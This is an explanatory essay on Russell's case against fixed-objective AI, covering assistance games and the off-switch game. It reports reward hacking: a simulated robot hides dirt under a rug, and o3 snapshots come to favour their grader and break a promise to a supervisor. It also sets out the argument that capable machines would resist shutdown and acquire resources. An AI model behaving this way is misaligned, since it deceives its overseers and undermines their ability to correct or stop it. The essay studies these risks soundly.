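# Stuart Russell's "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control"

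## The chapter and its case against fixed objectives

"Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control" is a six-page chapter by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of a standard textbook on AI. The problem of control is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Russell argues that the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective to pursue, makes this problem worse as machines improve. He proposes machines that pursue human preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are.

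Russell's chapter is on pages 19 to 24 of *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Prem and colleagues, 2022), an open-access collection of 46 short contributions from 60 people. The book grew out of the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, a May 2019 statement that followed a two-day workshop in Vienna. One of the manifesto's demands is that people shape technologies to human values and needs, rather than let technologies shape people. Russell quotes this demand and wants to go further, because people cannot necessarily put their values into words. He wants technology that is built to respond to those values, whatever they turn out to be.

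The proposal comes from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and the chapter restates the book's three principles. Russell's longer essay for the journal Daedalus, *If We Succeed* (2022), shares whole paragraphs with the chapter and often explains ideas that the chapter only mentions.

### The standard model

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a robot, a corporation or even a thermostat. The word does not imply acting on someone else's behalf. An objective is what a machine's builders want it to achieve, and they can write it as a goal to reach, a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the machine tries to maximise the total over time.

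Since actions have uncertain results, the machine needs a way to compare gambles. Expected utility provides it. Give each outcome $s$ a number $U(s)$ for how good it is, and weight that number by how probable the action $a$ makes the outcome:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

If a gamble gives a robot a 90 percent chance of earning 10 points and otherwise nothing, its expected score is 9, so it should take the gamble over a guaranteed 8.

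Russell traces the thinking behind fixed objectives to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by advising people to maximise the expected value of the outcome. Pierre Rémond de Montmort noticed in 1713 that a rational player of a game may have to act at random so that opponents cannot guess the next move. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, an inner measure of what an outcome is worth to someone. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern combined these ideas in 1944 using a set of axioms. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Any agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

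When AI emerged in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers needed a notion of intelligence. Some tried to imitate human thinking, but the field settled on rationality, which counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Russell calls the resulting approach the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

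He gives two instances. A planning system in a predictable world receives a cost for each action and a test for success, and finds the cheapest sequence of actions that passes the test. Satellite navigation is a familiar case. A reinforcement learning system handles a world with chance in it. It receives a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected value of

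$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Control theorists, statisticians and economists all do something similar, so Russell's criticism reaches well past AI.

### How a plausible reward goes wrong

The case against the standard model begins with a claim about people. Outside board games and laboratories, they can seldom state what they want completely and correctly. Checkmate really is all that a chess program's owner wants from it. The owner of a household robot wants a clean floor, but also an unbroken vase, a baby left asleep and a long list of other things that nobody would think to mention. The machine optimises whatever made it onto the list. (Russell's own example is the click-maximising algorithms of social media.)

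For decades, Russell has used a vacuum cleaner to illustrate the difficulty. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) consider judging a cleaning agent by how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) credits a later edition with a variant in which the machine ejects its dust to collect it again.

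Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the robot earns one point per unit of dirt it picks up, the floor holds four units, each pick-up takes one step and the discount factor is 0.95. A robot that cleans the floor and then stops earns $1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3$, or about 3.7 points. A robot that cleans the floor and then alternates forever between tipping one unit out and picking it up again earns about 11.6. The second robot is working correctly, and it scores about three times as high on the measure its owner chose.

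In the same footnote, Russell and Norvig recommend the obvious fix of rewarding a clean floor instead of collected dirt, but they admit that cleanliness is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. Measuring it requires a sensor, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might block its own vision.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built roughly this robot in simulation. Its world is a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The sensor counts cells that do not look dirty, so laying a rug over dirt raises the score as much as vacuuming it up, and taking dirt to the bin adds nothing. After 500 practice runs on the sensor's score, a small neural network scored 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered no dirt to the bin. (A score of 23 implies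 that three dirty cells had stopped looking dirty, while Osei's accounting for the run lists two, but the difference matters little.) Osei put the rug there on purpose and used a single floor plan, so the experiment shows how readily a learner takes such a shortcut once one exists, but not how often real rewards contain one.

Osei also tried patching the reward, adding a penalty for hiding dirt or still carrying it at the end, along with demonstrations of proper cleaning. The robot stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four units. But the penalty covered the only two tricks possible in this small simulated world. In a real house, the designer would have to foresee every trick, and a designer who could do that would have had little need for a patch.

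A wrong objective does not always do harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a precise condition, using the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. In this setting, the stated reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of choices in the opposite order from the true reward. If each room is worth 1 to the owner but the stated reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the stated reward gives 1 for each, its values are wrong but no pair of choices is reversed, so the robot can optimise it without ever making the owner worse off. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the stated reward becomes hackable, because the owner would prefer the kitchen alone (3) to the attic and bedroom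 together (2.5), but the stated reward ranks the two rooms higher.

Leaving something people care about out of an objective is worse than weighting it slightly wrong. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about many attributes of a world with limited resources and gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such objective indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Roughly, the machine sacrifices whatever the objective omits to get more of what it includes. Russell therefore needs to show that stated objectives contain mistakes an optimiser can exploit in ways that harm people, which is a stronger claim than the truism that they contain mistakes. The stronger claim seems very likely to hold in the open world, but in six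 pages he mostly asserts it.

### From a bad score to a loss of control

So far, the worst outcome is a dirty floor, and the owner can always switch the machine off. Russell then argues that a sufficiently capable machine would anticipate being switched off. To make sure it achieved its objective, it would gather physical and computational resources and defend itself against interference.

The argument uses ordinary expected utility. Suppose a machine's expected score is $V$ points if it runs undisturbed and zero if someone stops it at the start, which happens with probability $p$. Its expected score is $(1-p)V$ if it does nothing about this risk, and $V - c$ if it can eliminate the risk by giving up $c$ points. Prevention gives the higher expected score whenever $pV > c$. If $V$ is 100, the chance of interruption is 10 percent and prevention takes 1 point, the expected score is 90 without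 prevention and 99 with it. The same reasoning favors acquiring resources, since more computing power or money raises the odds of success for almost any objective.

Russell supports this with a warning from Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should eventually expect them "to take control". The quotations come from *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture Turing gave to the 51 Society in Manchester. *If We Succeed* cites the lecture correctly, but the chapter cites a BBC talk instead. In the BBC talk, *Can digital computers think?*, which aired on 15 May 1951, Turing said that even if people kept machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

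Turing's warning supports Russell's argument less directly than the chapter suggests. In the passage Russell quotes from, Turing imagined machines that never die and sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, but he did not mention misstated objectives. Russell presents that part as his own interpretation in the longer essay, where he says he believes Turing had in mind a future of machines pursuing fixed objectives that are "misaligned with human benefit". He adds that people will have given the machines those objectives, so the scenario doesn't depend on a machine becoming conscious and forming its own goals.

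The arithmetic comes out the same for nearly any objective, and the machine need not be hostile. But it must represent the fact that people might stop it, have some action that would prevent them, and look far enough ahead for the lost points to matter. At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.6 percent of an immediate one, so hardly any reward that distant would justify resisting. Osei's network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, could fool a sensor, but its world contains no operator and no switch. The many known cases of gamed rewards are good evidence that people misstate objectives, but much weaker evidence that machines will resist correction, because that prediction depends on capability and long-range planning, which a grid world does not test.

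Russell thinks the field went wrong by taking a definition of intelligence that suits humans and applying it to machines. In his view, people are entitled to pursue their own objectives but machines are not, so a better definition would have machines pursue ours. This is a moral premise, and someone who rejects it can still accept the rest of the argument. *If We Succeed* also gives a version without the premise, arguing that it is not rational for people to deploy machines with fixed objectives when there is a significant chance that those objectives diverge from their own. Russell keeps the standard model as a special case for when people can write down the whole objective.

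Both versions assume that designers decide what technology does. Edward Lee, who co-edited the volume with Werthner and colleagues, denies this in its opening chapter, "Are We Losing Control?". Lee describes technology as evolving together with its users, with engineers as "agents of mutation", and concludes that people never had control to lose and can at best nudge the process. If Lee is right, a better definition of AI would not be enough, because the designs that become common are the ones that propagate well.

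### Do language models have an objective?

In *If We Succeed*, Russell expected AI to move back, within the decade, towards modular systems built on logic and probability. So far it has not, and the leading systems of 2026 are large language models. It isn't obvious that an argument about machines with stated objectives applies to them.

Their training certainly follows the standard model. In the first stage a network learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of mostly human text, which amounts to imitation, and the objective is to make its prediction errors small. Later stages use rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward model $r$ to the comparisons, typically so that

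$$P(\text{people prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

An answer that scores 2 points above its rival should then win about 88 percent of the time. The engineers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier version trained by imitation. For tasks such as programming, an automatic grader can replace the human judgments, for example by running tests on the code.

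In RLHF, the reward model is usually a fixed objective while the language model trains against it, even though RLHF can look like Russell's own remedy because the reward comes from what people prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human approval, just as Osei's sensor is a proxy for a clean floor.

Even if all this is true, the finished model may not have an objective. Rewards shape a network, but the network need not contain any representation of them. Russell and Norvig drew this distinction in 1995, writing that goals "do not necessarily have to be represented within the agent", since they describe the measure by which we judge it. A pocket calculator's square-root function performs perfectly without representing any performance measure. If a language model is like that, a large collection of learned behaviours that happened to score well, then the step from objective to self-defence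 fails, because something inside the machine has to make the comparison between $pV$ and $c$.

Experiments can partly answer this question. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reward training teaches models to please their grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), and gave a shorter account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They accept that a model can earn reward without representing it, and call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

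Such a model is hard to spot, because it acts just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. So the researchers changed the beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents the grader favours one way of writing a piece of code and the users favour another. In the other copy's documents the two preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference between the copies:

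$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

$\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy writes code in style $f$, and the rival party's preference is always the opposite of the grader's. A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the rival's. In other runs, the rival is OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law.

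The team applied this to four snapshots from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late snapshots. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the growth was specific to the grader.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using it.

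| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late snapshot thus broke its word most of the time while believing that its developers wanted honesty. Its 87 percent rate was also close to its rate before it had read any invented documents. A test about falsifying regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

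The method also passed a reasonable check on two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. After that training, the average gap on one coding-style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The method did worse on a model that the team had trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

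Højmark and colleagues studied only a single training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the upward trend was mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. Training on millions of words of fiction may also change more in a model than the intended belief. Even so, the results are hard to explain if the model has only a bundle of habits. A model acting from fixed habit would not switch from breaking promises to keeping them because it had read that the grader likes honesty.

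That partly answers the objection. These models can adjust their behavior to what they believe will score well, which is one ingredient of Russell's argument. But the experiments didn't involve gathering resources or resisting an operator, so the conclusion that humans would lose control still depends on the assumptions about capability and planning. The findings also complicate Russell's remark that the dangerous objectives will be the ones people insert. OpenAI rewarded o3 for completing tasks, but over the run the model increasingly tended to side with whoever gives the reward, and better-written objectives might not have prevented this.

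## How a machine can serve preferences it does not know

Russell would replace the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

Russell uses both "preferences" and "behaviour" very broadly. A person's preferences are how they rank whole futures, all things considered, including gambles between futures. In *If We Succeed*, he counts commands, requests, inaction, artifacts and social structures as behaviour. For example, a fence around a flower bed is evidence about the gardener's preferences even when the gardener is absent.

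In one sense the machine's aim is fixed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gave the idea its mathematical form. The robot in the paper always has "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", but it does not know what that reward is. A waiter told to bring each table whatever it ordered is in a similar position, because the instruction never changes but the waiter still has to find out what each table ordered.

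The robot also mustn't adopt the preferences it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches people in the morning can work out that they want coffee, but it shouldn't come to want coffee itself. Russell (2024) made the same complaint about language models in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers. He argued that a system trained to imitate people will probably pick up human goals and pursue them for itself, and gave the example of chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them.

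### Uncertainty that the machine can resolve

In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine is seldom sure what state the world is in or what its actions will do. Russell finds it strange that they went on treating the objective as known, even in problems like recommending a medical treatment, where a machine can't know at the outset what the patient, the relatives and the insurer want. But he grants that this kind of uncertainty sometimes makes no difference. If the machine will never learn anything more about the objective, it can replace all the possible objectives with their average:

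$$\bar U(s) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, U_\theta(s)$$

Each $\theta$ is one hypothesis about what the person wants, and $U_\theta(s)$ is how good outcome $s$ would be if that hypothesis were true. Maximising $\bar U$ leads to the same choices as keeping track of every hypothesis.

Suppose a person wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A machine that can't ask should make tea, for an expected value of 0.6. It would do the same if its designers had given it fixed average values of 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee. Now suppose the machine can ask, but asking subtracts 0.1 from the score. For a machine that has kept its uncertainty, asking gives an expected score of 0.9, because it will always make the right drink. With the fixed values, tea is worth 0.6 whatever the person answers, so asking would only lower the score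 to 0.5.

This is why Russell says the main difference between his model and the standard one is the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running. It is also why an uncertain machine won't always ask. If the likelier drink has probability $p$, an answer is worth $1-p$, so if asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, the machine stops asking once $p$ passes 0.9. Questions are also less useful when mistakes are easy to correct. If the machine makes tea straight away, with a 0.4 chance of being wrong, and swapping it for coffee lowers the payoff by 0.2, its expected payoff is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.92$, compared with 0.9 for asking.

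In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a language-model assistant around this calculation. The assistant lists guesses about what the user means, weights them, simulates the user's answers and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, it often calculated that asking would bring no improvement. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. A language model simulated the users, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the method would work out what real people want.

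A machine can also be uncertain about how bad different mistakes are. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), a set of slides, considers an image classifier whose designers treat every mistake as equally bad until it labels a person a gorilla. If the classifier were unsure how bad each mistake would be, it could label the images that were safe to label, decline to label the others and ask people for more guidance.

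### One round of an assistance game

An assistance game is a game in which a human and a machine share one payoff, the human's, and only the human knows at the start what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Their definition has these parts:

- a set $S$ of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human, $A^H$, and another for the robot, $A^R$;
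- a rule $T$ giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible preferences, one of which, $\theta$, is the human's;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players receive;
- a prior $P_0$ over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximise the expected discounted reward. In the original definition both players move at once, but a version in which they take turns is easier to follow.

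The human moves first, knowing $\theta$. The robot sees the action $a^H$ and updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\, P(a^H \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\, P(a^H \mid s, \theta')}$$

Then the robot takes the action with the highest expected reward under its new belief, allowing for what it may learn later. Say the person in the kitchen takes down a large mug, which she does 80 percent of the time when she wants coffee and 20 percent of the time when she wants tea. The probability of coffee rises from 0.4 to $0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12)$, or about 0.73, and a robot that couldn't ask would now make coffee.

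The 80 and 20 percent figures model how this person behaves. Every assistance game needs such a model, and if it is wrong, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion even from good evidence.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a human who wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the game ends.

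Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ lies somewhere below 0.5, take the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples. She does better by making one of each:

| Human makes | Worth to her | Robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
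| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

By giving up 0.02 of her own reward, she raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50.

The same sums show when this sacrifice pays. For any $\theta$, two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$ in total, two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth $92\theta$, and the mixed option is always worth $1 + 50 = 51$. The mixed option is best when

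$$51 \ge 92(1-\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad 51 \ge 92\theta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \tfrac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \tfrac{51}{92}.$$

So she should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's replies are still the best ones if it knows she is doing this, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this example, teaching raises the expected total over all values of $\theta$ only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes what she does in just 11 percent of cases.

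The example shows how assistance games differ from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring the reward function a person is pursuing from their observed behaviour. Standard IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Such a person would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach the robot because its later actions affect her own reward, so nobody has to add teaching as a separate goal.

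Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a simulated grid where some areas are worth more than others. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of each run, and then the robot acted alone from a random starting point. An expert who went to the best spot and stayed there taught the robot little about the rest of the map. A teacher who visited several good areas did better on all three of the team's measures across 500 reward settings.

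Economists study a similar relationship between a principal, such as an employer, and an agent, such as an employee. The employee has their own desires, so the employer has to design pay that rewards the right work. If the office-supplies firm paid a worker for each item, the worker would always make 50 of each, even if the firm wanted only staples, because 100 items pay more than 90. A CIRL robot needs no pay, and any mistakes it makes come from not knowing $\theta$.

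The robot in an assistance game has no interests of its own only because the game defines it that way. The experiments on OpenAI's o3, in which a model trained on task rewards came to favour its grader over its developers, suggest that builders can't yet assume the same of a real machine. Assistance games describe which objective a machine should have, but builders still need a way to give it that objective.

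### Can such a robot do more harm than good?

Russell claims that people should expect to be at least as well off with a robot that solves an assistance game as without it, "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of the robot's prior.

The argument is short. If the robot can do nothing, and its mere presence costs nothing, then one possible pair of policies has the human acting as she would alone while the robot stands still. The best pair of policies can't be worse than that one:

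$$\max_{\pi^H,\, \pi^R} J(\pi^H, \pi^R) \;\ge\; J(\pi^H_{\text{alone}}, \text{do nothing})$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, averaged over the prior. It can be positive even when some people lose. Suppose the wrong drink is worth $-1$ and the machine can't ask. Making tea has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, which is better than making nothing, but the coffee drinkers would have been better off without the machine.

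If the prior is biased, even the average result can be negative. Suppose the right drink scores 1, the wrong drink scores −1, and asking first subtracts 0.1. A machine that assigns a 97 percent probability to tea makes it without asking, because the expected score is 0.94 for making tea and 0.9 for asking. If 60 percent of the people it serves actually want coffee, the average score is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$.

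The support of a prior is the set of possibilities to which it gives nonzero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's old probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the machine's prior rules out that a person wants water, the machine will never infer that they do, however often they ask for it.

A wrong prior can leave the human unable to correct the robot, even if it rules nothing out. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a human and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the shape the human wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape could take its next block at the side or on top. When the human places a block at the side, a robot using standard IRL raises the probability it gives the right shape from $b$ to $2b/(1+b)$. If $b$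 was below one third, the new probability is still below one half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top doesn't help her either, because that fits only the other shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects the human to be signalling. It treats the side block as a message and identifies the right shape in one step, whatever its initial belief. They acknowledge earlier concerns that such a robot may be more sensitive to whether the human is trying to teach, but argue that it still gives people more control over the outcome.

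Both the chapter and *If We Succeed* cite only the CIRL paper for the non-negative value claim. The claim doesn't appear in that paper's main text. The first of the paper's three theorems turns a CIRL game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker. The second shows that a robot that will learn nothing more should maximise the average reward (as in the tea example), and the third shows that an expert demonstration isn't always the best one. The claim does follow from the paper's definitions if the robot has a harmless way of doing nothing. Under those definitions, the human's true preferences are drawn from a prior that both players know, so a biased prior is excluded by assumption.

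So the claim is correct but rather weak, and it depends heavily on its conditions. It also assumes that the two players coordinate perfectly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players "clearly infeasible in reality". In his 2024 talk, Russell was more careful and said he thinks "under certain assumptions we can prove" that people will be happy with the result.

### Solving the games

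A guarantee about optimal play is of little use if nobody can compute how to play optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the planner can't see part of the state and works with probabilities instead. This made the problem much easier than a general game of this kind, but the planner still had to consider every rule the human might use to turn preferences into actions. In a cooking game where the human can add one of three ingredients or nothing, there are 16 such rules for two recipes and over a million for ten.

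*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this obstacle. Since the human knows everything relevant, a planner can calculate her best reply to each robot plan and ignore the other rules she might follow. The method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on how good each action is. The games that researchers solved were still tiny, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

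In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger problem. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house out of blocks, and the assistant can't see the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct change to the blocks earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this game. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks barely helped, and the researchers warned that this reward might give it a reason to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

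In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next moves, and a separate search algorithm, like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to plan. The researchers also needed a simulated human to train the assistant with. Simulated humans that only maximised reward built far faster than real people and predicted real people's actions badly, so the researchers combined imitation of real players with planning. With the resulting simulated human, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the number of actions the human took from 245 to 179.

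The team then tested AssistanceZero with real people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero scored 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of blocks people had to place or break. Participants liked that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, it learned from the correction and broke the others.

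This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than anyone had managed before, but weaker evidence that they beat current ways of training chatbots. The imitation-trained assistant corresponds to only the first stage of RLHF. The researchers left out the later stages because people would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The researchers also used the exact blueprint of a house to calculate rewards during training, and nobody has such a blueprint of a person's preferences about whole futures.

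Laidlaw and colleagues propose, but do not test, a version for language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden preferences would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge would see the full task description, the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user.

Parts of this idea have been implemented. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant, through conversations with a simulated user, to judge when a clarifying question is worth asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes closer, training the small model Qwen3-8B on how much value its questions recover for a simulated user. But even if the assistant is uncertain what each user wants, both papers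 train it on a judge's score, which is a fixed objective, as the reward model usually is in RLHF.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, studies a game repeated over $T$ rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The paper gives efficient learning methods for both players that in the long run earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall below that level grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

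No efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. To see why, suppose a person has five buttons and a hundred possible wishes. The assistant can do many jobs, each satisfying some of the wishes, but must assign one job to each button. Choosing the five jobs that together satisfy the most wishes is a problem called maximum coverage. A simple method is to pick the jobs one at a time, always taking the one that satisfies the most remaining wishes. If some five jobs could satisfy every wish, then at each step at least one job satisfies a fifth or more of the wishes that remain, so this method leaves at most $(1 - 1/5)^5$, or 33 percent, unsatisfied. With more buttons this bound rises towards $1/e$, or 37 percent, and in 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing anything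 better is NP-hard.

The limit concerns the worst case, and the hard games are those in which the human has fewer signals than wishes. Someone who can describe each wish in a sentence avoids this difficulty. But the learning methods rely on generous assumptions. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas the robot in the original CIRL game must rely on states and actions. The sequence of preferences must also be set before play begins. If an adversary can choose each preference after watching the earlier rounds, then with nine signals and ten preferences it can hold the players to an average of 0.5 per round in a game where the best fixed pair would have earned at least 0.9. That is less than the guaranteed 63 percent of the best, so the guarantee fails if a person's wishes can change in response to what the assistant does.

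## When such a machine lets people switch it off

A machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to stop people from interrupting it. Russell claims that a machine unsure of people's preferences has "a non-negative incentive to allow itself to be switched off", and that in general it will defer to human control. The result comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), written by the same four researchers, including Russell, who devised assistance games.

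### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, for example by disabling its off switch, which pays $U$;
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it ($U$) or switches the robot off (0);
- switch itself off, which pays 0.

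Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth $7 - 6 = 1$ on average. A rational human would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ on average.

The proof for the general case takes two lines. A rational human allows the action exactly when $U \ge 0$, so waiting pays $\max(U, 0)$. That is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, and the same must hold for the averages:

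$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The difference, $\Delta$, is the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone, and it is 6 in the example. $\Delta$ is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99 percent sure the action is good.

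The robot has a reason to defer to the human only if her choice depends on $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, the expected value of waiting would be some fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never higher than the better of acting immediately and switching itself off.

Russell's one-sentence version leaves out the most important condition, that the human is rational. The human's rationality makes the robot's incentive to allow shutdown non-negative, and the robot's uncertainty then makes it positive. The chapter mentions only the uncertainty, although it cites the same paper elsewhere for its treatment of imperfectly rational humans.

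### When the human makes mistakes

Let the human make the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

$$0.7 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.3 \times 20\,e = 7 - 13e,$$

which beats acting as long as $e$ is below $6/13$, or about 0.46. This robot would wait for someone barely better than a coin toss. But if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so the robot waits only if $e$ is below about 0.02.

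Let $G$ be the expected gain from the good cases and $L$ the expected loss from the bad ones. When acting looks better than doing nothing, the robot waits only if the human's error rate $e$ is less than $L/(G+L)$. As the robot grows more confident, $L$ shrinks and the robot tolerates less human error.

Sometimes people would not want a machine to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

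People also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this by letting the human allow the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

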